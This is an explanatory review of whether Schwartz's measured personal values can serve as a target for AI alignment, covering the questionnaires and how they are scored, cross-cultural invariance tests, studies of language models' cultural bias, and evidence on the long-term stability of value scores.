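# Measured Human Values as a Target for AI Alignment: How Well They Predict Behavior

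## What a measured value is and how it could serve as an alignment target

Personal values are the broad goals that people treat as important, such as safety, success, independence or the welfare of others. Psychologists have measured them with questionnaires since the 1930s. AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want, which requires deciding whether a system should match people's instructions, choices, interests or something else. Some AI researchers now propose measured values as the target. The system would receive a description of a user's value priorities, and its answers should reflect them.

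Most of the psychology behind this proposal comes from Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, his theory is the most widely used account of values in the field. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, defined a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in a person's life. Honesty, for example, can apply to a tax return, a football match and a marriage. Values are also tied to emotion, so people who prize independence get upset when someone threatens it. People use values to judge actions, policies and each other, though rarely consciously. Schwartz (2022) holds that people become aware of their values mainly when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another.

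Several concepts are easy to confuse with values. Suppose a woman cares a great deal about security. Her approval of a plan for more street lighting is an attitude, a judgment about one particular object. Her habit of worrying is a personality trait, an enduring tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. According to Steinert, traits describe what people are like, while values describe what they find important. People do not usually justify an action by pointing to a trait. Her neighbors' expectation that everyone locks the gate at night is a norm, which concerns a specific action. Her choice of a fixed-rate mortgage over a cheaper variable one shows a preference, a ranking of the options in front of her. Security could lie behind all of these, but so could other things. For example, she might have chosen the fixed rate because the broker offering it was friendlier.

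A measured value is a value construct, a quantity that researchers infer from several questionnaire answers because they can't observe it directly. A value profile describes one person's priorities among these constructs, either as a set of scores or as a written summary.

### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life that he considered universal: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. A later version of the theory divides several of these values further.

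| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal | Narrower values in the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | – |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | – |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by society's standards | – |
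| Self-enhancement | Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back whatever would upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Keeping up cultural or religious customs | – |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well | Caring; dependability |
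| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, justice and care for nature | Concern; tolerance; nature |

The rows follow a circle, so universalism at the bottom sits next to self-direction at the top. Schwartz chose this shape because pursuing one value helps with some of the others and hinders the rest. Achievement is beside power because someone who seeks success tends to gain status along the way. It is opposite benevolence because the same ambition leaves less time for a friend who needs help. Overall, the circle sets openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz notes that people can and do pursue opposed values, but through different acts at different times. He reported the same basic structure in samples from 67 nations.

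The circle yields a testable prediction. A behavior or attitude that relates most positively to one value should relate less positively to each successive value in both directions around the circle. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives the example of religiosity, which relates most positively to tradition and least positively, or most negatively, to hedonism.

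A single act usually involves several values at once. Going to church can express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while going against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. According to Schwartz, the trade-off among these values guides the act, and each value's weight depends on how relevant it is to the act and how important it is to the person. A questionnaire measures only the importance. Getting from a person's value profile to a choice also requires judging which values are relevant to the situation, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

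*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the circle more finely, into 19 values, and tested the result on 6,059 people in ten countries. It split the broader values and added two on the borders between them, humility and face, which means protecting one's public image. The researchers wanted narrower values because a broad one can hide which of its parts is predictive. In a study covering Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but concern for one's own safety did not. The ten-value version combines the two concerns into one security score.

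Schwartz regards the circle of values as continuous, like a color wheel, so there is no true number of values and researchers can divide it into four, ten or 19 as suits their purpose. The choice matters for an AI developer because two users with identical ten-value profiles could still disagree completely about immigration.

### How the Portrait Values Questionnaire works

In Schwartz's first questionnaire, people rated abstract terms such as "social justice" as guiding principles in their lives, and respondents with little schooling struggled with it. The Portrait Values Questionnaire uses short descriptions of people instead. One description, which measures self-direction, begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and adds that she likes to do things her own way. Respondents rate how much the person described is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6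 ("very much like me").

The questionnaire never uses the word "value". Schwartz had respondents compare each portrait with themselves because he expected that comparing themselves with the portrait would make them think about everything else they know about themselves. The version in the European Social Survey, a poll that has run every two years since 2002, has 21 portraits and takes most people two to five minutes. The version that measures all 19 values has 57 portraits.

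GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the scoring of the 21-item version. The researcher first reverses the raw codes, which run the other way in that survey, so that a higher number means greater importance. The score for each value is the average of its items. The researcher then subtracts the person's average across all the items, a step called centering. Here are two invented respondents on a cut-down questionnaire with six items:

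| | Security | Self-direction | Achievement | Average of all six items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 6, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 4 | 5.0 |
| Ana's averages | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | |
| Ana's centered scores | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | |
| Ben's ratings | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 3.0 |
| Ben's averages | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | |
| Ben's centered scores | +1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | |

Ana rates security higher than Ben does, but Ben rates it further above his other values. Schwartz recommends centering the scores because people differ in how readily they give high ratings, and because in his theory the relative importance of values is what guides behavior. But Ana may really care more about all three values than Ben does, and centering removes that difference along with any difference in how they use the scale. The centered scores give an order of priorities, which suits a system that has to make trade-offs on someone's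 behalf, but they don't show how strongly the person feels about the values overall.

Schwartz built on the work of Milton Rokeach, who had people rank two lists of 18 values each, one of end states such as self-respect and one of ways of behaving such as politeness. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, asked people to choose among goals for their country and used their choices to classify them as materialists or postmaterialists. Moral foundations theory sorts moral judgments into a few categories, such as care, fairness and loyalty, so it covers only morality and not everything a person might want.

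Direct comparisons of these instruments are rare. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, gave seven value measures to 271 psychology students in Cardiff and had to drop four of the measures, mostly for low reliability. Of the remaining three, Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire best predicted helping behavior, environmental behavior and mental health.

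### Correlation, variance explained and reliability

A correlation, written *r*, describes how closely two measures go together across people. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they rise in perfect step). In Hanel and colleagues' data, the importance students gave to protecting nature correlated at .48 with how often they reported doing things like turning off unused lights. The importance they gave to achievement correlated with the same behavior at .00. A correlation between a value score and a measure of behavior is called a value-behavior correlation. The broader term, predictive validity, refers to how well a score predicts an outcome that wasn't used to build it.

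Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. For .48 that is .23, so differences in the value score account for 23 percent of the variance in reported behavior, and the other 77 percent comes from everything else, including measurement error. If both measures follow bell curves and two students are picked at random, the one who cares more about nature will also report greener behavior about 66 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The highest correlation between any of the 19 values and helping behavior was .29, which corresponds to about 59 times in 100. The students described their own behavior in the same survey that asked about their values, which probably inflates these figures.

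Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are, either over repeated use or between its items. Consistency between items is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1. Schwartz gives an average alpha of .57 for the ten values in the 21-item questionnaire, which is low, and .77 for the same ten in the 57-item one. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* and found that the 57-item questionnaire also measured 15 of the 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

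Low reliability matters because noise in a score weakens its correlations with other measures. In the Cardiff study, the nature items had an alpha of .87 and the behavior scale had an alpha of .69. Dividing the observed correlation of .48 by the square root of .87 × .69 gives .62, an estimate of what the correlation would be without noise in either measure. A psychologist testing a theory of values can fairly quote the .62, but an AI system would have to use the noisy value score. For alignment, it is therefore fair to correct only for noise in the behavior scale, which gives .58.

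### Two kinds of target

With a construct-level target, a system should match value constructs or a value profile rather than particular choices. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) takes this approach, using scores from the 57-item questionnaire to steer a language model's advice.

The established approach, behavioral reward inference, estimates a reward function that would explain people's choices. A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Chatbot developers use a version of this approach. People read two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model learns to give higher scores to the answers people preferred, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. The raters' values influence the chatbot through their choices, so developers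 don't have to ask them what they value.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh make two separate objections to this. The first is that the usual methods pool people's choices into a single model for everyone, although good advice on whether to give up a job and look after a parent depends on who is asking. A developer could meet that objection by fitting a separate reward function to each user. The second objection is to relying on choices at all. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that records of what a user did or preferred are fragments, bound to the situations they came from, while values are stable principles that should carry over to situations nobody has recorded. People who ask for advice often bring new situations. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *VALUEFLOW* that preferences tend to capture surface choices, while values explain why people make them. Their position is more modest, though,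 because they want to use values in addition to preferences.

The defenders can point to an example from survey research. Inglehart's short list of national goals included fighting rising prices. Schwartz cites a 1999 study by Clarke and colleagues that replaced that goal with creating more jobs, which substantially changed the number of people classified as materialists. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. It seems unlikely that people's deepest priorities changed with the economic news, so the items were probably picking up economic conditions.

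But a goal broad enough to apply in every situation may give little guidance in any particular one. Two people who both value loyalty can disagree about what it requires, a point Steinert takes from the psychologist Gregory Maio. Schwartz allows that people's priorities in a particular setting, such as work, may vary around their general ones. There is also an old worry that people endorse values on questionnaires without acting on them, which is why Schwartz thought it critical to show that the answers relate to actual behavior.

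Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that they aim only to make the priorities in a model's responses reflect the user's own, not to predict the user's choices. But their case still depends on prediction, because they favor values over records of past choices on the grounds that values predict behavior and generalize. If the scores had no bearing on what a person would do or endorse, a response that matched them would reflect little more than the person's answers to a questionnaire.

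### The argument as six premises

The case for values over inferred rewards needs all of the following.

1. Values are comparable across cultures. A given security score has to mean roughly the same thing in Lagos as in Oslo, or one questionnaire cannot serve users in both. The technical condition is measurement invariance: the questionnaire relates to the underlying construct in the same way in different groups.
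2. Values are stable. A profile from January should still describe the same person in December, and preferably some years later.
3. Values predict behavior. People with different scores should act differently, in the direction the theory leads one to expect and by enough to be useful.
4. Values predict behavior in new situations. This is the defenders' distinctive claim, and correlations with familiar, habitual behavior cannot establish it.
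5. Values predict better than inferred rewards do. Scores could pass every test so far and still lose to a plain record of what the person chose before, which many systems collect anyway.
6. Developers can build a system whose behavior follows a value profile. This can hold even if the earlier premises fail, since a model might follow a profile faithfully when the profile is a poor guide to the user.

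## Whether values have the same structure across cultures

The premise that values are comparable across cultures contains two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that values form the same circle everywhere, so that people who prize security also tend to prize conformity and care less about stimulation. The second is that scores mean the same thing everywhere, so that a 5 for security reflects the same level of concern in every country. The circle could be universal even if the scores weren't comparable, because people in one country might consistently give higher scores than people elsewhere who care just as much.

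### Testing for the circle

Psychologists usually look for the circle with multidimensional scaling. A program takes the correlation between every pair of the 19 values and plots each value as a point on a plane, so that strongly correlated values are close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones are far apart. The ordinary procedure doesn't assume a circle, so researchers can check whether the points form a ring and whether they appear in the predicted order.

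Schwartz and colleagues tested the predicted order of values in 15 samples from ten countries and found that it largely held. In *Value Tradeoffs Propel and Inhibit Behavior* (2017), a four-country study mainly about behavior, Schwartz, Cieciuch and others found that the observed order correlated at .99 with the theoretical one. Even a correlation this high allows some differences in order. If five pairs of neighbors among the 19 values traded places, the rank correlation would still round to .99.

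The 49-group study by Schwartz and Cieciuch is a much broader test. Researchers around the world collected the data between 2017 and 2020, using 32 language versions of the 57-item questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch pooled the correlations, counting each group equally, and mapped the result. All 19 values appeared in the order the theory predicts.

They then drew a separate map for each group, rotated it to fit the pooled map as closely as possible, and measured the match on each axis with Tucker's phi, which equals 1 when two sets of coordinates are proportional. By convention, a phi above .90 counts as a match and one below .85 as a mismatch.

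The two axes group the values differently from the oppositions described earlier. The horizontal axis separates social values (self-transcendence and conservation) from personal ones (openness to change and self-enhancement), and all 49 groups matched on it. The vertical axis separates growth values (self-transcendence and openness) from self-protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). On this axis, 40 groups matched, three (Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines) did not, and six fell in between.

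The study included neither Nigeria nor Norway, so it can't show whether a profile means the same thing in both countries. Sweden matched on both axes. Ghana, the only one from West Africa, was among the three groups that failed to match, but its sample was only 400 people, with an average age of 23, who answered in English. South Africa was the only other group from sub-Saharan Africa.

The circle also appears when people don't rate the importance of values. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in the United Kingdom and Brazil to compare the meanings of values, for instance by sorting them into piles or arranging them in space. The results broadly matched Schwartz's model. This makes it less likely that the circle comes from the way people use rating scales. But security may lie near conformity partly because the two ideas are similar in meaning, and not only because the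 same people pursue both. That would help explain why some language models reproduce the circle when they answer the questionnaire.

Children seem to show the structure early. In *The development of social values in childhood and early adolescence*, Murcia-Álvarez, Tendais and colleagues review 45 papers on children aged 5 to 14 and report that most studies found a clearly differentiated value structure.

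### Where the circle flattens

In the 49-group study, groups tended to match the pooled map better on the growth axis if their countries scored higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, health and schooling (*r* = .48).

Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, examined this pattern in 376 samples from 104 countries, with about 467,000 respondents. They analyzed the correlations directly because a map shows only relative distances. Two values can be far apart on a map and still correlate positively if the other pairs correlate more strongly.

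As the theory predicts, openness to change correlated negatively with its opposite, conservation, in every sample, and so did self-enhancement with self-transcendence. The results for neighboring values on the circle fit the theory less well. Openness to change and self-transcendence, the two growth values, are neighbors, yet they correlated negatively almost everywhere. So did conservation and self-enhancement, the two self-protection values. The other neighboring pairs mostly correlated positively. In most countries, then, people differed mainly in whether they leaned toward social or personal values, and the contrast between growth and self-protection was weak.

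That contrast was stronger in richer countries, where neighboring values were closer to independent of each other. National income alone explained up to 40 percent of the differences between countries in these correlations. Rudnev and colleagues describe value structure as tending toward one dimension in poorer countries and two in richer ones. Following the psychologist Abraham Maslow, they explain this by saying that people who have to worry about survival concentrate on protecting themselves, and turn to growth once they feel safe. But more schooling had the opposite effect to more income, which they had not expected and which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of development.

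The same paper also summarizes a 2016 study by Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt that sorted Europeans into five groups by their value profiles. Four of the groups, with about 80 percent of the people, lined up along the contrast between social and personal values. The fifth gave high importance to both openness and self-transcendence, and it had no members among respondents in some of the less developed countries.

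For an AI system, the same score can therefore mean different things in different countries. A high self-transcendence score in a poorer country probably comes with high conservation and low openness. In a richer country, it is less useful for inferring the rest of the profile. Rudnev and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why an earlier study found that self-transcendence predicted welcoming attitudes toward immigrants more strongly in richer countries. In poorer countries, a high score may partly have reflected low openness, which would make attitudes less welcoming.

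Faulty questionnaires could in principle produce the whole pattern. Rudnev and colleagues think this is highly implausible because they found the pattern with three different questionnaires. Their argument is reasonable but weaker than it looks, because the World Values Survey adapted its items from the European Social Survey and all three questionnaires are based on Schwartz's theory.

Centering, which subtracts each person's average rating, is a more serious complication. If four scores must sum to zero and vary about equally, their correlations will average about −.33, whatever people care about. When Rudnev and colleagues repeated the analysis without centering, almost all the correlations turned positive, even between opposed values. But the ranking of the correlations and the effect of national income on the correlations between neighboring values stayed similar. So the difference between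 rich and poor countries looks real, but a negative correlation between two centered scores doesn't prove that the values conflict.

The same issue affects a result from the United States that seems to contradict the theory. In *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample*, Lavender Forsyth, Chaudhuri and Atkinson (2023) gave the 57-item questionnaire to 489 Americans and checked eight of its 19 values. They concluded that only five worked as intended. Achievement correlated positively with benevolence, its supposed opposite. The two self-direction values did not correlate negatively with tradition or conformity, and they correlated positively with benevolence and universalism.

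This is weaker evidence against the circle than it appears. Lavender Forsyth and colleagues describe using mean scores and don't mention centering, and opposing values normally correlate positively when scores are uncentered. The theory predicts only that opposites correlate less positively than neighbors do. Self-direction is next to universalism on the circle, so Schwartz would expect them to correlate positively. The 6,867 Americans in the 49-group study also matched the pooled map on both axes. Still, the result is a useful warning to developers that a system looking for trade-offs in raw ratings may not find any.

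The structure is harder to confirm in China. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) reports that Schwartz left four of five Chinese samples out of his original 20-country analysis because they fitted poorly. Dropping samples that don't fit makes a theory look more universal than it is, so the early evidence deserves less weight. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later reanalysis that found a relatively poor fit in five of six Chinese samples. The researchers who did the reanalysis then surveyed 10,652 Chinese students and found the circle. They suspected that the earlier samples had been too small.

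Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues surveyed 532 people from 31 ethnic minorities and started their scaling program from the theoretical circle, which should have favored the theory. Only 12 of the 19 values appeared where the theory predicts. Both kinds of benevolence were next to the security of society, and humility was among the self-direction values. Wang and colleagues surveyed 9,590 people, about half of them under 18, and found that the circle broadly held, but some of the 19 values were in different positions. The four broad groups seem to be more consistent across cultures than the 19 narrower values, but developers would need the narrower values to predict something like views on immigration.

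### Whether the circle exists within one person

Most of this evidence comes from correlations across people. A negative correlation between security and stimulation means that people who rate security higher than average tend to rate stimulation lower than average. It doesn't show that any one person's ratings decline steadily around the circle from the value they rate highest. A personal assistant needs evidence closer to this within-person pattern, because it has to weigh one user's values against each other.

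A method called unfolding places people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) reports results for five samples: 2,261 residents of Britain, 151 American adults, two groups of students in Britain and 75 students in Iran. With centered ratings, the values formed a circle in every sample, with people scattered inside it. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017) concluded that almost every person's priorities follow the circle.

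The circular shape is weak evidence for the theory. Researchers convert ratings into distances by subtracting them from a constant, and Borg and Bardi note that a very large constant arranges the values in a ring with the people bunched in the middle, whatever the data. They also say that the right constant is unclear for centered ratings. The order of the values around the ring is therefore a better test, and it largely matched the theory. The circle also appeared with raw ratings, where the choice of constant is clearer, but the map then needed a third dimension, which reflected how highly each person rated values in general.

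Other researchers found more exceptions. A 2014 study by Gollan and Witte, as summarized by Rudnev and colleagues, reported that the circle fitted quite well for more than 70 percent of European respondents, and less well in Southern and Eastern Europe. A system may therefore be unable to safely infer one value from its neighbors for more than a quarter of users. It could still measure each value separately, as the full questionnaire does.

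### When scores are comparable

Even a perfect circle in every country wouldn't make the scores comparable. To test that, researchers model each questionnaire answer as

x = intercept + loading × value + error

Here x is the rating a person gives to an item, and value is the person's unobserved level of, say, security. The loading is how much the rating rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the rating expected from someone at the zero point of the value scale, so it reflects how easy the item is to agree with. Researchers then ask how much of this equation is the same in different groups:

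- **Configural invariance**: the same items measure the same values in every group. Loadings and intercepts may differ.
- **Metric invariance**: the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit difference in the value has the same effect on ratings everywhere.
- **Scalar invariance**: the intercepts are equal too. Only then does the same average rating imply the same average value.

Suppose that people in countries A and B care equally about their personal security, with an average of 2 on the unobserved scale, and that the loading is 1 in both. In A, the intercept is 2.5, so the average rating is 4.5. In B, the translator chose a milder word for "dangerous", which makes the item easier to agree with, so the intercept is 2.8 and the average rating is 4.8. Anyone comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that people in B care more about security.

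Centering scores on each person's overall average barely helps. If all three personal-security items in the 57-item questionnaire rise by 0.3, that average rises by only 0.3 × 3/57, or about 0.02, so the centered score is still 0.28 too high. In the 49-group study, the middle half of the groups had average personal-security scores between 0.22 and 0.37. A small difference in translation could therefore move a country from the bottom of that range to well above the top.

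Within country B, however, the shift doesn't change the correlation between scores and behavior, because it raises everyone's rating by the same 0.3. Those who care most about security still score highest. A difference in loadings would be worse. If the loading in B were 0.5, two people who differed by a full unit in the value would differ by only half a point in their ratings, and a rule fitted in A to predict behavior from scores would make inaccurate predictions in B.

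### What the tests found

The 21-item questionnaire in the European Social Survey does only moderately well on tests of whether values have the same structure across countries. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) reviews tests by Davidov and others, who had to merge some neighboring values, leaving seven instead of ten. The seven had metric but not scalar invariance. So the survey can be used to compare how values relate to other things in different countries, but comparing country averages may be misleading.

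Schwartz and Cieciuch got a similar result with the longer questionnaire. They judged each model by its comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and by two other measures. As a rule of thumb, making the loadings or intercepts equal should not lower the index by more than .01. For the self-transcendence values, the index fell from .953 to .947 when they made the loadings equal across the 49 groups, and to .877 when they made the intercepts equal too. Conservation showed the same pattern. Openness to change barely passed the metric test. The self-enhancement model needed adjustments to pass the configural test, and then narrowly failed the metric test. No group of values came close to scalar invariance.

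Schwartz and Cieciuch take the metric result as evidence that values have virtually the same meaning in all 49 groups. This slightly overstates the result, because they tested four sets of values separately and never fitted all 19 values together. The self-enhancement model also fitted worse in less developed countries, where people seemed to distinguish less between achievement, wealth and power over others.

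Scalar invariance was not expected across so many groups, but it may hold among smaller sets of similar countries. Some evidence supports this. An earlier test in eight Westernized countries found full or partial scalar invariance for ten of the 19 values across most of the countries. Cieciuch and colleagues reanalyzed those data with an approximate test, which allows small differences between countries, and all 19 values passed. These differences may not matter for some uses, but they could still change the order of two countries with nearly equal averages.

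There is less evidence on moral foundations than on Schwartz's values. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, counted 34 articles using Schwartz's values and only ten using moral foundations. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019) tested the short Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies and found the expected five foundations, but the loadings differed between rich Western democracies and other societies, so the questionnaire showed configural but not metric invariance. A developer who used it across cultures would have weaker grounds for comparing even correlations than with a measure of Schwartz's values.

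### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Researchers disagree about how much these tests matter, most sharply over the World Values Survey. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel used the survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression. Welzel later built an index of "emancipative values", which combines support for autonomy, equality, choice and having a voice.

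Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations from the World Values Survey*, tested the survey's value measures and found them comparable only among a few rich Western democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that the items in an index don't need to correlate in the same way in every country, because the index is a sum of parts that the researcher defines in advance. A price index likewise adds up rent and bread, whether or not their prices move together. They argued that an index should instead be judged by whether a country's average predicts what it should, such as how democratic the country is, and they showed that it does.

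In 2021 Welzel, Inglehart and two colleagues added a statistical argument in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*. Rating scales have end points, so if almost everyone in a country gives the top answer, answers there vary little. The items then correlate weakly, and the invariance test fails even though people understood the questions.

Meuleman and colleagues responded in *Why Measurement Invariance Is Important in Comparative Research* that models designed for answers on short scales deal with the end-point problem. They also objected that checking an index against democracy scores already assumes that the index is comparable. If people in democracies answer the items differently for some other reason, the biased index will still correlate with democracy.

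Meuleman and colleagues seem to be right on this last point, but the price-index defense has a more direct problem for AI alignment. It may justify a national index as a summary of public opinion, but not a value profile as a target. The case for construct-level targets is that something behind a person's answers also guides their choices, and a sum of selected parts need not correspond to any such thing.

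### What different uses in alignment require

| What the system does | What has to hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks one user's values against each other | The items measure the intended values in the user's culture, and items for different values are equally easy to agree with | Mostly supported for the former; tests between groups don't address the latter |
| Applies one rule for predicting behavior from scores in several cultures | Metric invariance, and a similar relation between values and behavior | Metric invariance holds or nearly holds across 49 groups |
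| Treats a user as high or low on a value compared with people elsewhere | Scalar invariance | Fails across 49 groups |
| Compares a model with country averages | Scalar invariance across the countries, and for the model too | Fails across 49 groups; the extension to models is a further assumption |

Ranking one person's values is the least demanding use, and the one that personal assistants mostly need, but it still requires assumptions. If the benevolence items are more agreeable than the power items, nearly everyone will appear to put benevolence first. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that metric invariance is enough for comparing value hierarchies across cultures, but the item equation suggests otherwise, because the shifted intercept in country B would push security up the ranking there just as it raised the average.

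A developer can also compare people across countries without noticing. Telling a model that a user "cares strongly about security" usually implies a comparison with other people. If those people live in other countries, the comparison requires scalar invariance. Comparing users with others from their own country avoids that problem.

Whether a benchmark that compares models with countries needs measurement invariance depends on what it claims to measure. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) compared the distribution of a model's answers to survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. Claiming that the model answers these questions much as Americans do doesn't require invariance, but concluding that it shares Americans' values does.

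In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on Inglehart and Welzel's two-scale map of values. The models' answers were near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When asked to answer as someone from a given country, the newer models gave answers closer to that country's own for 71 to 81 percent of countries.

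These are the same two scales that Alemán and Woods criticized. Shifts of a few tenths of a point wouldn't make Sweden look like Jordan, so the broad finding is probably safe, but small improvements in distance are much less certain. The model is also another group with its own intercepts and loadings, and its answers have to fit the item equation too. A chatbot trained to be agreeable may rate every considerate-sounding item highly, and its distance from a country's average would then partly measure its agreeableness.

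## How stable value scores are

A stored value profile is useful only if it still describes the person after they fill in the questionnaire. Psychologists call values stable in three senses. Retest stability means people give the same answers a few weeks later, before much can have changed. Rank-order stability means people who score higher than others on a value still do so years later. Mean-level stability means the average score in a population stays the same.

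Here are three invented people rating security from 1 to 6, with two possible futures:

| | Dana | Emil | Farid | Average | Correlation with first survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | |
| One month later | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Ten years later, after a war | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Ten years later, after three different lives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The retest has no measurement error in either future. After the war, everyone cares more about security, but the three people are still in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two tests is 1. In the other future, Dana and Farid have traded places, but the average hasn't changed.

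In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) surveyed 811 high school students in Germany and neighboring countries at the start and end of a school year. Correlations between the two surveys ranged from .58 to .68, which psychologists usually count as good stability. But on average, the students rated power and achievement as more important at the end of the year, and benevolence and universalism as less important.

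### Retests and long panels

Bardi and colleagues cite retest correlations for value scores of around .90 over a month and .60 over two years. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. The .90 may be inflated by people remembering their earlier answers. By either set of figures, a fair part of the apparent change over two years is already there after a few weeks, so that part is probably noise.

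Several studies have followed the same people for longer. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, surveyed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 over three years and found their priorities highly stable, except that conservation among women was most stable at age 50 and less so afterward. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 young adults three times over eight years. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, used seven surveys of a Dutch panel between 2008 and 2020. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* covers 465 teenage students.

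| Study | People | Interval | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* | 465, aged 15–18 | 3 years | .30 to .56, depending on the value |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270, aged 20–28 | 4 years | .69 on average, then .77 over the next 4 years |
| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599, aged 16–84 | 1 year | .53 on average |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | .44 on average |

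The Dutch correlations are about as high over three years as over one, and only moderately lower over twelve. If values kept changing as fast as the one-year figure seems to imply, the correlation would be close to zero within a decade. Most of the loss in the first year must therefore be noise or passing fluctuation. Dividing the twelve-year correlation (.44) by the one-year correlation (.53) gives .83, a rough estimate of how stable the lasting part of the scores was over the other eleven years. If two Dutch people are picked at random, the one who scores higher on a value will still score higher about 68 times in 100 after one year, and about 65 times in 100 after twelve.

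These figures may somewhat overstate how stable values are. Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys, 24 percent of the original panel, and those people were older and slightly better educated than the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu objected to this and analyzed 10,860 members of the same panel, aged 25 to 70, who had answered at least once. They found that people's values kept changing through adulthood, with larger changes among younger adults.

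The two teams also scored the same answers differently. The panel uses Rokeach's list of values, so researchers must sort its items into Schwartz's categories. Leijen and colleagues put "freedom" under self-direction, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu put it under universalism. "Social recognition" was the only item for power in one analysis and part of achievement in the other. These differences make findings about which values change less reliable than the overall pattern.

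### Changes within one person's priorities

A personal assistant needs to know whether a user's priorities stay in the same order. Leijen and colleagues measured this by correlating each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 with their ordering in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but a quarter of the people were below .47. Among Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start, the median was .51 and a quarter were below .29. Vecchione and colleagues found more stable orderings among young adults over shorter periods. Three quarters of their respondents had correlations above .45 over the first four years and above .61 over the next four.

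Even the high correlations between a person's value rankings at different times partly reflect priorities that most people share. Dutch respondents, for example, put benevolence first and stimulation last on average, so two strangers' rankings would also correlate positively.

Average scores also move with age. Over the twelve years, the importance of stimulation to Dutch Millennials fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while the importance of security rose by a little less. The oldest generation hardly changed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) found that values changed up to about age 40 in two German panels, one of 1,209 peace activists over 18 years and one of 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age, and self-enhancement fell. But the general population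 survey measured conservation by asking how important it was to have children and a happy partnership, so some of the rise in conservation may only reflect people starting families in their thirties.

### Comparison with personality traits

The usual benchmark for the stability of traits is Roberts and DelVecchio's *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (2000), which combined 152 longitudinal studies. Over 6.7 years, trait scores correlated at .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and about .74 between 50 and 70. Value scores were at least as stable as this among the young adults in Vecchione and colleagues' study, though over only four years, and less stable in the Dutch panel.

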